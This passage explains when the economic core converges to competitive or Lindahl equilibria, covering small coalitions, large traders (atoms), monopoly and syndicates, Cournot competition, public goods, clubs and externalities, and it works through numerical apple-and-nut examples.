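The faster rate means that almost every trader is nearly content with their bundle at the rate of exchange they actually got. It doesn't make the outcome any fairer to the nut owners, whose bundles still differ from the market outcome by an amount proportional to 1/r. Anderson also pointed out in 1994 that smoothness is a strong assumption in this literature, because it requires that indifference surfaces never reach the edge of the set of possible bundles, so everyone with an income must buy some of every good.

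### Cores that shrink slowly

Debreu's theorem has exceptions. He reports that in 1975 Shapley found replica economies whose cores converge arbitrarily slowly. Shapley conjectured that, for any fixed concave utility functions, convergence is slower than the inverse of the number of traders only for a set of endowments of measure zero. Debreu confirmed this for smooth preferences and also showed that the exceptional set is closed, so an economy outside it stays outside after any small enough change in endowments.

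In the earlier economy with three equilibria, A and B each start with 2 units of one good and about 0.772 of the other. If the smaller endowment is instead exactly 7/9, or about 0.778, the three equilibria merge into one, at a price of one nut per apple. This variant shows how slow convergence can arise.

Near this equilibrium, a change in the rate of exchange hardly affects the balance of trade. If A and B trade efficiently at ρ nuts per apple, with ρ slightly above 1, A's bundle is worth only about 0.013 (ln ρ)³ nuts more than A's endowment. This excess is so small, compared with the roughly 1/(9r) nuts the others would lose by excluding one A, that they accept rates far from equilibrium. The range of rates in the core therefore shrinks only like the inverse of the cube root of r. The highest rate in the core is about 1.23 nuts per apple with 1,000 traders of each type, and about 1.02 with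 a million. In the ordinary apple and nut economy, it is 1.0005 with 1,000 of each type.

The three measures of distance give very different results here. At 1.23 nuts per apple, A has a utility of about 1.70, compared with 1.65 in equilibrium, but A's bundle is worth only about 0.00012 nuts more than A's endowment. Judging by budgets alone, one would conclude that the economy had practically reached equilibrium. If the smaller endowment is near 7/9 but not equal to it, the usual rate eventually returns, but the closer the endowment is to 7/9, the larger the economy must be before this happens.

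### If only small groups can make deals

The theorems so far allow any coalition to form, even one that contains all but one of the traders, which is hard to imagine in a large market. In a continuum, coalitions with arbitrarily small shares of the population are enough to block, but even those contain infinitely many people. In *The Edgeworth Conjecture with Small Coalitions and Approximate Equilibria in Large Economies*, Barman and Echenique (2019) defined the κ-core as the set of allocations that no coalition of κ or fewer traders can block, and asked how large κ must be for these allocations to be nearly competitive.

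Their standard is stricter than an average. With prices that add up to 1 and h types of trader, an allocation is ε-Walrasian if every trader's spending is within ε of their income, and every bundle that a trader prefers costs more than their income minus ε/h. The theorem applies to replica economies with ℓ goods in which utility functions are smooth and strongly concave, so they curve downwards by at least a fixed amount α. If λ is the maximum steepness of the utility functions, which are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 in the original economy, every allocation in the κ-core is ε-Walrasian whenever

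κ ≥ (16/α)(λℓh/ε + h²/ε²),

provided that there are at least κ copies of each type.

The proof starts from the convex hull of preferred trades in Debreu and Scarf's theorem, but avoids rounding irrational weights. Suppose the hull contains a trade that leaves ε/h of every good unused. This trade is an average of preferred trades, and strong concavity ensures that those need not be very large. An approximate version of Carathéodory's theorem shows that some average of κ of them, with repetitions allowed, lies within ε/h of the original average. The new average still leaves some of every good unused, so κ people of the corresponding types can block. If no group of this size can block, the hull does not contain the trade, and a surface separating the two gives the prices.

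The required coalition size does not depend on the size of the market, so a market of a billion people needs no larger coalitions than one of ten million if it has the same types. But the guaranteed size can be very large. With two types and ε = 0.01, the second term alone gives 640,000/α people, and the bound grows with the square of the number of types. If everyone is different, the condition on copies fails and the theorem doesn't apply. Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 1979 that coalitions of limited size are enough without replicas and under much weaker assumptions, but his guarantee concerned the average error. According to Barman and Echenique, turning it into a guarantee for every trader would make the coalition size depend on the size of the economy.

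The bound is a worst case, and much smaller coalitions are enough in the apple and nut economy, although the theorem does not formally cover it because √(xy) is not strongly concave. With at least three traders of each type, coalitions of two apple owners and three nut owners, or the reverse, keep t between 0.449 and 0.551, and every such split is ε-Walrasian for ε = 0.01. Even t = 0.56 meets this standard. If an apple costs 0.56 and a nut 0.44, everyone is exactly on budget, and nobody could save more than 0.005 by switching to an equally good bundle. Yet the apple owner's utility is 27% higher than the nut owner's, while the two are equal at market prices. Small coalitions can thus bring the economy close to equilibrium in terms of budgets while still leaving a good deal to bargain over.

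### Testing an allocation

Barman and Echenique use the same geometry to test whether markets could sustain a given allocation without taxes or subsidies, as a policy maker might want to know. Checking directly whether the allocation is in the core would mean going through every coalition, and 100 people can form about 10³⁰ of them, so they look for prices instead. An allocation is ε-Walrasian exactly when the trade that leaves ε/h of every good unused is outside the hull of the trades that traders would find at least as good. For any list of prices, a computer can separately find the cheapest trade that each trader would find at least as good. A standard search method can use the answers to find a surface that separates the first trade from the hull, or show that none exists.

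The test's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and the test works even if no two traders are alike. It also produces the prices when they exist. Finding an equilibrium from scratch is computationally hard in general. For piecewise-linear concave utilities, even finding an approximate equilibrium is hard, but Barman and Echenique adapted their test to these as well. The test is easier because it starts with an allocation and searches only for prices, while finding an equilibrium means searching for both.

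## What happens when some traders are large?

In all the convergence results so far, each trader's share of the economy shrinks towards zero as the market grows. Even Anderson's bound is uninformative if one person owns half of all the apples no matter how many people join. Aumann suggested in 1964 that many real markets need a mixed model, in which some traders are points in a continuum and others are individually significant.

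A mixed market has a continuum of small traders and some large traders, called atoms. An atom has positive size and cannot be split, so a coalition must include all of it or none of it.

Economists have disagreed about what an atom could represent. Hildenbrand found it hard to see what a giant trader could mean economically in a model without production or accumulation, where people have to consume everything they own. As HET Website's *Atoms Revisited* recounts, Jean Gabszewicz and Jacques Drèze suggested in 1971 that an atom could be a syndicate, meaning a group of small traders who leave all decisions to one representative. Hildenbrand replied that the members would then need identical preferences, endowments and final bundles, which a syndicate doesn't guarantee.

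Cave (1980), in *Losses Due to Merger*, explains that when some traders form a syndicate and agree to act as one, no coalition can include only some of them. With fewer coalitions that can block an allocation, the core usually grows.

### One owner of all the apples

Suppose one atom owns all the apples, one unit, and a continuum of nut owners together own one unit of nuts. Everyone still has utility √(xy), and the competitive equilibrium is still t = 1/2. We can add the small traders' utilities by weight, as before.

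Any useful coalition must include the atom. With a share β of the nut owners, it can reach a total utility of √β, while the same people have t + β(1 − t) under the split. So for β below 1 the coalition blocks when

t < √β/(1 + √β).

The right-hand side approaches 1/2 as β approaches 1, so the atom can defeat any split that gives it less than 1/2 by leaving out some of the nut owners. At t = 0.45, for example, the atom and 81% of the nut owners get a total of about 0.896 under that split, but could get 0.9 by trading only among themselves.

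Nut owners used to block splits above 1/2 by excluding a few apple owners. They cannot exclude part of an atom, and there are no extra nut owners to bring in, so the core allocations that treat nut owners alike run from t = 1/2 to t = 1. Adding more and smaller nut owners does not shrink this range.

Equal treatment is no longer guaranteed either. In a replica economy, the worst-off traders of each type could block unequal treatment by forming a coalition, but here the atom needs all the nut owners to balance its apples. If the atom has utility 0.75, half the nut owners could have 0.1 and the other half 0.4, and no coalition could block this allocation. An efficient allocation is in the core exactly when almost no nut owner has more than 1/2. If some had more, the atom could exclude a few of them and share the gain with everyone else, because each nut owner adds only about 1/2 to total utility.

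This is an instance of a general result. Shitovitz (1973), in *Oligopoly in Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, proved that in the core of a mixed market, a small trader's final bundle is never worth more than the trader's endowment at the prices that support the efficient allocation. In our example, those prices are one nut per apple. A nut owner who gets half of each good has a bundle worth exactly one nut, and any nut owner who gets less has a bundle worth less than one nut.

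### Two owners of the apples

If two identical atoms each own half the apples, one atom and a share β of the nut owners can together reach √(β/2), compared with t/2 + β(1 − t) under the split t. At t = 0.6, one atom and three quarters of the nut owners block because they can reach 0.612 instead of 0.6. At t = 0.51, any share of nut owners between 50% and about 54% is enough. As t approaches 1/2, the coalition's share of nut owners must get closer to half, but for every t above 1/2 some coalition blocks. For every t below 1/2, one atom with slightly fewer than half the nut owners blocks.

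With two atoms, equal treatment also holds again. Either atom could join the worse-off half of the nut owners and reach a total of 1/2. If nut owners were treated unequally, or one atom did worse than the other, at least one of these coalitions would be getting less than 1/2 and could block the allocation. So only the competitive allocation is left in the core, although each atom still owns half of all the apples.

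The atoms need not be the same size. If one owned 99% of the apples and the other 1%, the smaller one could block any split above 1/2 by joining with slightly more than 1% of the nut owners. Shitovitz gives the example of a town with a hundred-room hotel and a three-room hotel of the same quality. In the core, the small hotel is enough to bring the price of every room down to the competitive level.

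### Two theorems about large traders

These calculations are special cases of two theorems. Shitovitz's theorem requires at least two atoms, all of the same type. Their endowments may differ in size but must contain goods in the same proportions, and their preferences must be convex. Under these conditions, the core equals the set of competitive allocations, even if the atoms own the entire supply of some good. Michael Farrell had found a similar result in 1970 for replica economies with a fixed number of traders, at least two, on one side and a number growing without limit on the other.

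Gabszewicz and Mertens (1971), in *An Equivalence Theorem for the Core of an Economy Whose Atoms Are Not "Too" Big*, allow atoms of different types but limit their size. In the HET Website's version of the result, the core equals the set of competitive allocations if the atoms' share of each type's total weight, summed over all types, is at most 1. If there is only one atom, the sum must be strictly less than 1.

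| Who is large | Sum of shares | Does the condition hold? |
|---|---|---|
| One atom with all the apples | 1 | No, because there is only one atom |
| Two atoms with all the apples | 1 | Yes |
| One atom with 99% of the apples, small owners with the rest | 0.99 | Yes |
| One atom with 60% of the apples, another with 60% of the nuts | 1.2 | No |

The HET Website presents a short proof of Shitovitz's theorem that Joseph Greenberg and Shitovitz gave in 1986. Let the small traders have total size 1, and take an allocation that is not competitive.

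1. Break every atom into a continuum of small traders with the same preferences, and give each of them a proportional share of the atom's endowment and bundle. By Aumann's theorem, some coalition in this new economy blocks the allocation.
2. By Vind's theorem, blocking coalitions exist in every size short of the whole economy. Let α be the size of the worst-off atom, and choose a blocking coalition of size 1 + α. At most 1 of this can come from the original small traders, so at least α comes from the broken-up atoms. Scale the coalition down until this part is exactly α.
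3. Replace these former members of atoms with the worst-off atom itself, which receives the average of their new bundles. Each of them preferred the new bundle to one at least as good as the atom's. With convex preferences, the atom therefore prefers the average, and the coalition can block in the original economy.

Step 2 requires more than one atom. With only one, a coalition of size 1 + α would be the whole economy, which cannot block an efficient allocation. Step 3 requires atoms of the same type because one atom has to replace pieces of several atoms.

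Vind's theorem is about a continuum, so its proof does not cover finite economies directly. M. Ali Khan showed in 1976 that Shitovitz's result holds approximately in large finite economies, provided the atoms are not arbitrarily large.

### Large traders who bargain while everyone else faces prices

The last row of the table shows what can happen when the atoms are too big. Suppose an apple atom owns 60% of the apples, a nut atom owns 60% of the nuts, and small traders own the rest. In the core, no small trader can have more than 1/2, because everyone else would do better without that trader. But equal numbers of small apple owners and small nut owners can reach an average of 1/2 by trading among themselves. So every small trader gets exactly 1/2, as at market prices.

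The two atoms still have something to bargain over. If the nut atom refuses to trade with the apple atom, it can trade only with small apple owners, who own two thirds as many apples as it has nuts. Together they can reach √0.24, or about 0.490, of which the small apple owners already have 0.2. The nut atom will therefore accept as little as 0.290, compared with 0.3 at market prices. The same is true of the apple atom, so either can gain up to about 3% at the other's expense. If the atoms owned at most half of each good, each could find enough small traders to balance its whole endowment, and the atoms would have nothing to bargain over.

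Drèze, Gabszewicz and colleagues (1972) studied this possibility in general in *Cores and Prices in an Exchange Economy with an Atomless Sector*. They call an allocation competitive for the small traders if there are prices at which each small trader has the best bundle they can afford, whatever the atoms have. They give sufficient conditions for an allocation to be competitive for the small traders if it survives two kinds of objection, one from coalitions made up only of small traders and one from everybody except such a coalition. These are the two objections that fixed every small trader at 1/2 above.

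### When being large is a disadvantage

A single seller of apples does at least as well in every core allocation as in competitive equilibrium. Shitovitz asked whether this is always true when a market has exactly one large trader. Aumann (1973), in *Disadvantageous monopolies*, answered no, with three examples in which a monopolist can do worse in the core than in competitive equilibrium.

Small traders never gain money at a core allocation and the monopolist never loses it, but the prices used to value their bundles can differ from one core allocation to another. If these prices are less favourable to the monopolist than the competitive ones, it can hold a bundle worth more than its endowment and still be worse off than at the competitive allocation. In the apple and nut economy, one-to-one prices support every efficient split, so a trader who gains money also gains utility.

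Later work showed limits to these examples. For economies with one atom and one type of small trader, *Advantageous monopolies* (1977) proves that in each core allocation the monopolist does at least as well as in some competitive allocation, if the core allocation treats the small traders equally or if they all have the same homogeneous preferences (which depend only on the proportions of goods in a bundle, as √(xy) does). Another example shows that the result can fail without these conditions. According to Cave, Samet proved that the problem cannot arise if all utility functions are differentiable.

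Forming a syndicate can also leave its members worse off. Suppose two people own two left gloves each, three people own one right glove each, and every matched pair is worth $1. Right gloves are scarce, and the only core outcome gives each right-glove owner the full $1. If the left-glove owners kept anything, two of the right-glove owners could do better by joining whichever left-glove owner asked for less. Now suppose the three right-glove owners merge. The merged trader needs both left-glove owners to match all three gloves, so each of them adds $1 to the total and can demand up to $1. The core now gives the merged trader anything from $1 to $3. Merging cannot raise the three owners' combined share, since they already received all $3, but it can lower it, because two of them can no longer break away to trade with just one left-glove owner.

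Cave found losses of this kind under most of the solution concepts he examined, including the Nash bargaining solution. If three people divide $1 and get nothing without agreement, the Nash solution gives each a third. If two of them bargain as one, the solution gives half to each side, so the partners get a quarter each. Cave proved that when the parties can transfer utility freely, every syndicate of two or more loses in this way unless it includes everybody. The loss occurs because the solution divides the gains equally among negotiators, however many people each represents. Cave thought it unrealistic that, in this model, all either side can do is refuse to agree.

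### Are two sellers really enough for competition?

Many economists found Shitovitz's result hard to believe. The HET Website traces the result to the way contracts work in Edgeworth's account. Suppose the large hotel charges a hundred guests $100 each and the small one charges three guests $50 each. The small hotel can drop its guests and offer rooms to three of the large hotel's guests for $70 each. The small hotel and its three new guests all gain, so the allocation is not in the core. In practice, the large hotel could fill its empty rooms with the three guests the small hotel dropped and would have little reason to cut its price, but the core ignores such replies.

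Okuno, Postlewaite and Roberts reached a different result in 1980 using a model without coalitions, according to *Cournot-Walras Equilibrium as a Subgame Perfect Equilibrium* (Busetto, Codognato and Ghosal, 2008). Each trader offers quantities for exchange, and prices adjust until the market clears. Large traders keep their power even where Shitovitz's theorem implies that the core is competitive. Okuno and his co-authors concluded that the model with atoms was sound and that the core was the wrong solution concept for it.

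The two-atom apple market shows the difference. Each atom chooses how many apples to sell, as in Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 model, while the nut owners take the price as given. The nut owners spend half their nuts on apples at any price, so if the atoms offer e₁ and e₂, an apple costs (1/2)/(e₁ + e₂) nuts. Atom 1 ends up with 1/2 − e₁ apples and (1/2)e₁/(e₁ + e₂) nuts. When each atom chooses its best quantity given the other's, each sells 1/6 of an apple instead of the competitive 1/4. With n equal sellers, total sales are (n − 1)/(2n − 1) by the same calculation.

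| Number of sellers | Apples sold | Nuts per apple | Sellers' utility (per unit of apples owned) | Nut owners' utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 1.50 | 0.577 | 0.408 |
| 3 | 0.400 | 1.25 | 0.548 | 0.447 |
| 10 | 0.474 | 1.06 | 0.513 | 0.487 |
| 100 | 0.497 | 1.005 | 0.501 | 0.499 |
| Competitive equilibrium | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Competition develops gradually in this model, whereas two sellers are enough for full competition in the core. Busetto, Codognato and Ghosal give an example in which the two atoms also compete with a continuum of small apple owners. In competitive equilibrium, an apple costs 0.2 nuts and each atom sells half of its apples. When the atoms choose quantities strategically, each sells only about 38%, and the price rises to about 0.246. Codognato and Gabszewicz constructed a similar counterexample earlier.

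A market may not be competitive even with infinitely many sellers. In *Noncooperative Oligopoly in Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, Busetto, Codognato and Ghosal describe a market with infinitely many atoms in which no equilibrium of the quantity-setting game is competitive. Infinitely many atoms can fit into a finite economy only if most are tiny, with sizes such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the first few are still large.

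Many quantity-setting models assume from the start that some traders act strategically and others take prices as given, without explaining why. The 2008 paper addresses this with a two-stage game in which the atoms move first and the small traders respond. The small traders behave like price-takers because each is too small to affect prices.

A defender of the core can also point out that quantity-setting leaves gains from trade unused. With two sellers, total utility is 0.577 + 0.408, or about 0.985, when the traders could reach 1. The inefficiency persists only because nobody can propose a further deal after the market has cleared. According to HET Website, Edgeworth saw this in the case of monopoly. A monopolist who only names a price reaches a definite but inefficient outcome. If the parties can also bargain over quantity, they reach an efficient outcome, but which one is indeterminate.

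Bargaining of that kind can be worse for small traders than monopoly pricing. Suppose the single apple owner sells a tenth of the apples at the market-clearing price of five nuts each. The seller's utility is then about 0.67 and the nut owners' about 0.22. The core contains an allocation that leaves the nut owners at 0.22 but gives the seller about 0.78. The seller can achieve this by offering an all-or-nothing package instead of a price. Busetto, Codognato and colleagues (2023), in *Antitrust in the Edgeworth Box*, prove a general version for markets where one atom owns all of one good and small traders own all of the other. For any monopoly outcome in which the atom uses its power over prices, the core contains an allocation that is better for the monopolist and no better for the small traders. They call this the Shitovitz paradox, after a 1997 paper by Shitovitz. Busetto, Codognato and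 colleagues (2025), in *Monopoly in Bilateral Exchange*, extend it to an older definition of the monopoly solution.

The 2023 paper also proves that, unlike the monopolists in Aumann's examples, a quantity-setting monopolist is never worse off than in competitive equilibrium, because it can always offer the competitive quantity. Aumann had complained that the core fails to show the monopolist's power. He wanted a theory for all markets that would produce price-taking by small traders when applied to a monopoly.

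Collusion is a separate objection. At t = 0.75, both apple owners in the two-atom market do better than at market prices, and both know that undercutting would destroy the advantage. This allocation is outside the core because one of them could gain by defecting, but two sellers who meet every day might well keep to it. If they can make a binding agreement, the core can be defended by treating them as one atom, which restores its range from t = 1/2 to t = 1. But the modeller must then decide in advance which traders act as one. Cave concluded that no solution concept is likely both to match intuitions about mergers and to apply to any grouping of the players without modification. He proposed instead to model how the groups form.

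## What happens when goods are shared or trades affect outsiders?

An atom, meaning a trader who is large relative to the whole market, keeps its bargaining power because a group can't leave out just part of it. When goods are shared, a range of possible terms can remain in the core even if every trader is small, because a group that breaks away loses whatever everyone else was contributing.

### A group that pays for its own supply

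A public good is one that a person can enjoy without leaving less for others, such as a radio broadcast. (An outcome that many agents with the same values all want is similar, which will matter when we return to acausal trade.) Suppose people own only a private good, such as money, and can turn each unit of it into one unit of a public good. Person i keeps xᵢ units of the private good, and everyone enjoys the same total supply, G, of the public good.

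In the version of the core that economists usually take from Foley (1970), in *Lindahl's Solution and the Core of an Economy with Public Goods*, a breakaway group must pay for its own supply and gets nothing from what outsiders provide. A coalition S therefore blocks an allocation if there are amounts yᵢ for its members and a supply H such that

Σ yᵢ + H = Σ ωᵢ (both sums over the members of S), and each member i prefers (yᵢ, H) to (xᵢ, G).

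For public goods, the counterpart of competitive equilibrium is the Lindahl equilibrium, which the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl proposed in 1919. Everyone gets the same quantity of the public good but pays a different price for it, whereas in a market everyone pays the same price and chooses a different quantity. The personal prices add up to the cost of a unit, and at those prices everyone wants the same quantity. For example, suppose one person has utility x + 4√G and another has x + 2√G. If the first pays 2/3 per unit and the second pays 1/3, both want 9 units, and their payments of 6 and 3 cover the cost.

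A Lindahl equilibrium is always in the core, for nearly the same reason that a competitive equilibrium is. If every member of S preferred a new plan (yᵢ, H), each would find it too expensive at their personal price pᵢ, so yᵢ + pᵢH > ωᵢ. Adding up over the coalition gives

Σ yᵢ + (Σ pᵢ)H > Σ ωᵢ.

The members' prices add up to at most 1, but the coalition must pay the full cost of H, so the plan costs more than the members own. In an exchange economy, a coalition's bill at market prices equals the value of what its trades use up. Here, the coalition must also cover the share that outsiders used to pay, and this extra cost prevents coalitions from blocking many other allocations.

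### A group of s people gains s²

Suppose each person has utility x + 2√G, where x is their consumption of a private good and G is the supply of a public good, and each unit of the public good takes one unit of the private good to make. Compared with keeping their endowments, a group of s people who supply G units gain 2s√G − G in total. This is largest when √G = s, so the group supplies s² units and gains s² in total. The average gain is s, so it doubles when the group doubles in size.

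If the population is divided into two groups of r people, they gain (2r)² = 4r² together, and either group alone gains r², a quarter of that. Each group can therefore refuse any deal that gives it less than 1/4 of the total, so neither can get more than 3/4.

Mixed coalitions do not narrow this range. If the first group's share is θ, a coalition of a members from the first group and b from the second receives 4r(θa + (1 − θ)b) and could gain (a + b)² on its own. The second amount minus the first is a convex function of a and b, so it is largest when each of them is either 0 or r. We therefore only need to check the first group, the second group, and everybody together.

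In the Lindahl equilibrium with n people, each person pays 1/n per unit, wants n² units, pays n in total and has a net gain of n. Each group gets half of the total gain. But the core contains every split that gives a group between 1/4 and 3/4 of the total gain, however large n is.

In the apple and nut economy, a trader's contribution to the total fell towards the market payoff as more traders joined. With the public good, excluding one person lowers the total from n² to (n − 1)², a loss of 2n − 1. That is nearly twice the Lindahl gain of n, so the others would let a person take more than n to avoid losing that person's contribution.

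Equal treatment also fails. Suppose the gains of n identical people are 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 2n − 1. Any s of them together gain at least 1 + 3 + … + (2s − 1) = s², which is at least as much as they could gain on their own, so no coalition can block. With two people, an individual's gain in the core ranges from half the Lindahl gain to 1.5 times it, and with ten, from a tenth to 1.9 times. The core therefore widens as the group grows, which Allouch (2010) describes as a well-known possibility for public goods in *A core-equilibrium convergence in a public goods economy*.

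The example requires endowments to grow with the population, because if one group gets 1/4 of the total, each of its members pays 3r, and people with fixed endowments would run out of money. If 10,000 people each owned one unit, no more than 100 of them could keep anything in an efficient outcome, because any larger number could gain by all giving a little more. Nearly everyone would give everything, both in the core and in the Lindahl equilibrium, leaving almost nothing to bargain over.

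We can avoid the growth in endowments by changing the utility function to x × G and giving everyone one unit. The efficient supply is then n/2, and in the Lindahl equilibrium everyone pays half a unit. The core still allows one group of r people to pay 1/4 each while the other group pays 3/4 each. Members of the second group keep 1/4 and enjoy r units, for a utility of r/4. On their own, they would keep 1/2 each and enjoy r/2 units, which gives the same utility. The condition for any other coalition to block is also the same as before, so the range does not change with r.

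Soon after Foley's paper, Muench (1972), in *The core and the Lindahl equilibrium of an economy with a public good*, constructed an economy with a continuum of people in which the core and the Lindahl equilibria differ. Jean-Claude Milleron published another counterexample that year. Allouch concludes that convergence is "the exception rather than the rule" when goods are public.

Foley's proof that Lindahl equilibria exist helps to explain these failures. It treats each person's use of the public good as a separate private good, with the producer making all of these goods jointly. The Lindahl prices are then ordinary prices for these private goods. But each one has only one possible buyer, and every newcomer adds another good along with another trader. As in the thin markets with a continuum of specialised goods, a larger population doesn't give anyone more competitors.

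### When the core shrinks after all

Conley's *Convergence Theorems on the Core of a Public Goods Economy* (1992 working paper, published in a journal in 1994) gives two conditions under which the core does converge to the Lindahl equilibria. The best supply of a public good usually rises with the population, so the Lindahl equilibrium changes as the economy is copied. Conley therefore defines convergence to mean that the proportion of people whose payments differ noticeably from their Lindahl payments falls to zero. He worked with copies because he found a continuum of people hard to interpret when goods are public. In a continuum, the total supply is infinitely large compared with any one person's private consumption, so it is unclear which finite economy the model represents.

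The first condition, asymptotic satiation, is that the amount people would pay to go from a given fraction of the current supply (say half) to the whole of it falls to zero as the supply grows. Conley's example is cable television. Someone with ten channels might pay a lot for ten more, but someone with a thousand would hardly notice another thousand. The two utility functions above don't meet this condition. With x + 2√G, doubling the supply is worth more as G grows. With x × G, it is always worth half of a person's private consumption.

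The utility function x + 1 − e^(−G) meets the condition. A group of s people supplies only ln s units and gains s − 1 − ln s in total, so its average gain approaches 1 instead of rising without limit. Suppose again that there are two groups of r people.

| People in each group (r) | Core range of one group's share, utility x + 2√G | Core range of one group's share, utility x + 1 − e^(−G) |
|---|---|---|
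| 1 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.418 to 0.582 |
| 100 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.487 to 0.513 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.498 to 0.502 |

Conley's proof shows why satiation helps small groups block allocations. Suppose a fixed proportion of the population each pay at least ε more than their Lindahl payments, however large the economy becomes. If these people leave, they can each pay ε/2 less than before and still raise a fixed fraction of the old budget. They get only a fraction of the old supply, but in a large enough economy satiation makes this loss worth less to each of them than the money they save, so they can block the allocation.

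The second condition, strict nonsatiation, is nearly the opposite. It requires the value of one more unit of the public good, measured in private goods, to stay above some positive minimum no matter how much of the public good there is. In a large economy, even a small fraction of the people would then gain by jointly giving up more of their private goods, so efficiency requires nearly everyone to give up nearly everything, as does the Lindahl equilibrium. Conley thinks this condition has little practical interest and remarks that it might describe the tastes of people in utopian communities. But it shows that convergence can occur when the advantage of large groups is very strong, as well as when it disappears.

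Between these extremes, the core usually stays too large. Conley reports that a companion paper proves the two conditions are almost necessary, and that the core doesn't converge for most economies.

Other economists have recovered convergence by changing their assumptions about what people value. Allouch considers people who get satisfaction from their own giving, called "warm glow". He assumes that once others give more than a certain amount, their further gifts don't affect a person's welfare. Giving is then like buying a private good, and the core shrinks to a version of Lindahl equilibrium that also has prices for the warm glow.

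Florenzano and del Mercato (2006), in *Edgeworth and Lindahl-Foley equilibria of a general equilibrium model*, develop Milleron's suggestion that the value of a public good depends on the size of the group using it. When the economy is copied, people care about the average provision rather than the total, and a breakaway group divides its provision by its own numbers. If we divide G by the number of users in the square-root example, a group of any size gains exactly 1 per member, so a member no longer loses by joining a smaller group. They prove that allocations that survive in every replica can then be supported by Lindahl prices. This depends on crowding that exactly cancels the advantage of size, so it doesn't apply to a broadcast or to knowledge, which more people can use without loss.

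### Clubs and local public goods

Many shared goods become less attractive when too many people use them. Suppose a swimming club with s members gives each member a gain of s(20 − s)/100. The best size is ten members, who gain 1 each. In a town of 1,000 people, a hundred clubs of ten can give everyone a gain of 1. If anyone gained less, the ten worst-off people would have less than 10 in total and could do better by starting their own club. So each person must get exactly 1 in the core, and groups of ten are large enough to ensure this.

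A town of 1,003 people can't be divided entirely into clubs of ten, so the average gain must be below 1. The ten worst-off people can then always do better by forming their own club, so the core is empty. But the shortfall is small, since 97 clubs of ten and three clubs of eleven give an average gain of about 0.9997. If starting a new club reduces each member's gain by at least 0.001, an equal division is stable. Economists call the set of outcomes that are stable given such small losses an approximate core.

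Wooders (1983), in *Approximate Cores of Replica Games and Economies*, proved that approximate cores are nonempty in all large enough replicas if two conditions hold. Combining two separate groups must never lower what they can achieve, and the average payoff must stay below some limit however large the economy becomes. The swimming clubs satisfy the second condition, called per-capita boundedness, because the average payoff there never exceeds 1. The result allows for external effects and goods that cannot be divided, and Wooders applies it to local public goods, which benefit only the people in one place.

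According to *Approximate cores of games and economies with clubs*, per-capita boundedness holds in a general model of large economies exactly when small groups can achieve nearly all the gains from cooperation. This ability of small groups is the main difference between a club and a pure public good. Ten people can get all the benefits of a swimming club on their own, whereas in the s² example even 90% of the population can get only 81% of the total gain. Allouch reports that when crowding limits the best size of a group, the formation of clubs and communities eventually leads to a competitive equilibrium.

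### What will the outsiders do?

So far, we have assumed that a breakaway coalition gets nothing from outsiders. But it may be impossible to stop the coalition from enjoying a public good that others provide. Outsiders can also affect it through other externalities, which are effects of people's actions on those who are not party to them, such as smoke from a factory. How well the coalition's members do then depends on what outsiders do as well as on the coalition's own endowments and trades, so the definition of blocking is incomplete until we specify how everyone else would respond.

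A coalition might assume the worst about how outsiders will respond, and block an allocation only if it has a plan that makes all its members better off whatever the outsiders do. The alpha-core is the set of allocations that no coalition can block in this sense. A coalition might instead assume that each outsider acts alone and does what is best for themselves, given what everyone else is doing.

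In the square-root example with three people, the group can gain 9. The table also includes a third response, in which the remaining people keep cooperating with each other.

| Response of the outsiders | Gain of one person who leaves | Combined gain of two people who leave | What an individual can get in the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case: they supply nothing | 1 | 4 | 1 to 5 |
| Selfish: each acts alone | 5/3 | 4 | 5/3 to 5 |
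| They keep cooperating with each other | 4 | 4 | The core is empty |

If we assume that the others respond in the worst possible way when someone leaves, we get Foley's core. If they respond selfishly, nobody cooperates, and the three people supply only one unit in total, whose cost we assume they share equally. If the other two continue to cooperate, they supply four units, which the person who left enjoys for free. That is worth 4, so each of the three would have to gain at least 4 to stay. Their gains would have to total at least 12, but only 9 is available.

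The worst-case assumption makes blocking as hard as possible, so the alpha-core contains the core under every other response. But the outsiders may have to hurt themselves to carry out the threat. For example, countries that leave a climate agreement would have to expect the remaining countries to burn as much fuel as they could, even if this badly harmed those countries too. The selfish response is more believable in such cases. *The core of an economy with multilateral environmental externalities* uses a response of this kind and proves that the core is nonempty. The proof constructs a joint plan for cutting pollution, with payments between countries, that no smaller group can improve on. This shows that a stable agreement exists, but not that the range of stable agreements shrinks as the number of countries grows.

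Even the worst-case assumption doesn't guarantee a stable outcome. Shapley and Shubik's *On the Core of an Economic System with Externalities* (1969) introduced a game in which each person has a bag of garbage and must dump it in somebody's yard. Nobody can stop others from dumping in their yard. Each bag costs 1 to the person who ends up with it, and people can pay each other compensation.

With three people, the total payoff is always −3, because every bag has to end up with someone. Any two people can dump both of their bags on the third, who can dump only one bag on them, so each pair can guarantee itself a total of −1. An outcome in the core would therefore have to give every pair at least −1. Adding up this requirement over the three pairs counts each person twice, so twice the total would have to be at least −3. But twice the total is −6, so the core is empty. With n people, any coalition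 of n − 1 can guarantee itself −1, and by the same argument the core is empty whenever n is greater than 2.

The instability arises because people can impose harm that others cannot refuse. Nakayama discusses the garbage game with the wards of Tokyo in mind and also considers a version in which a coalition can pay to keep out garbage from outside. If keeping it out were free for everyone, a breakaway group would have to expect outsiders to refuse its garbage, leaving the group with its own bags. Nobody would then gain by leaving an arrangement in which each person keeps one bag, so this arrangement would be in the core.

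### Pollution in a very large economy

If a group is too small to noticeably affect outsiders, we don't need to know how the outsiders would respond. Hammond, Kaneko and Wooders (1989), in *Continuum economies with finite coalitions*, used this idea to study widespread externalities, which no individual can noticeably affect. These include greenhouse gases and traffic congestion, but not noise within a family.

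One model has a continuum of traders but allows only coalitions with a finite number of members. The f-core is the set of allocations that no such coalition can improve on, ignoring a null group of traders. Unlike Aumann's coalitions, a finite coalition might consist of just one apple owner and three nut owners.

Hammond, Kaneko and Wooders proved that the f-core is the same as the set of competitive equilibria in which each trader takes both prices and the total externality as given. According to *Mass-Economies with Vital Small Coalitions* (Hammond and colleagues, 1985), the f-core, Aumann's core and the competitive allocations all coincide if there are no externalities. With widespread externalities, the f-core still matches the competitive allocations, but Aumann's core is difficult even to define, because a coalition with a positive share of the population can change the total amount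 of pollution, which raises again the question of how outsiders would respond.

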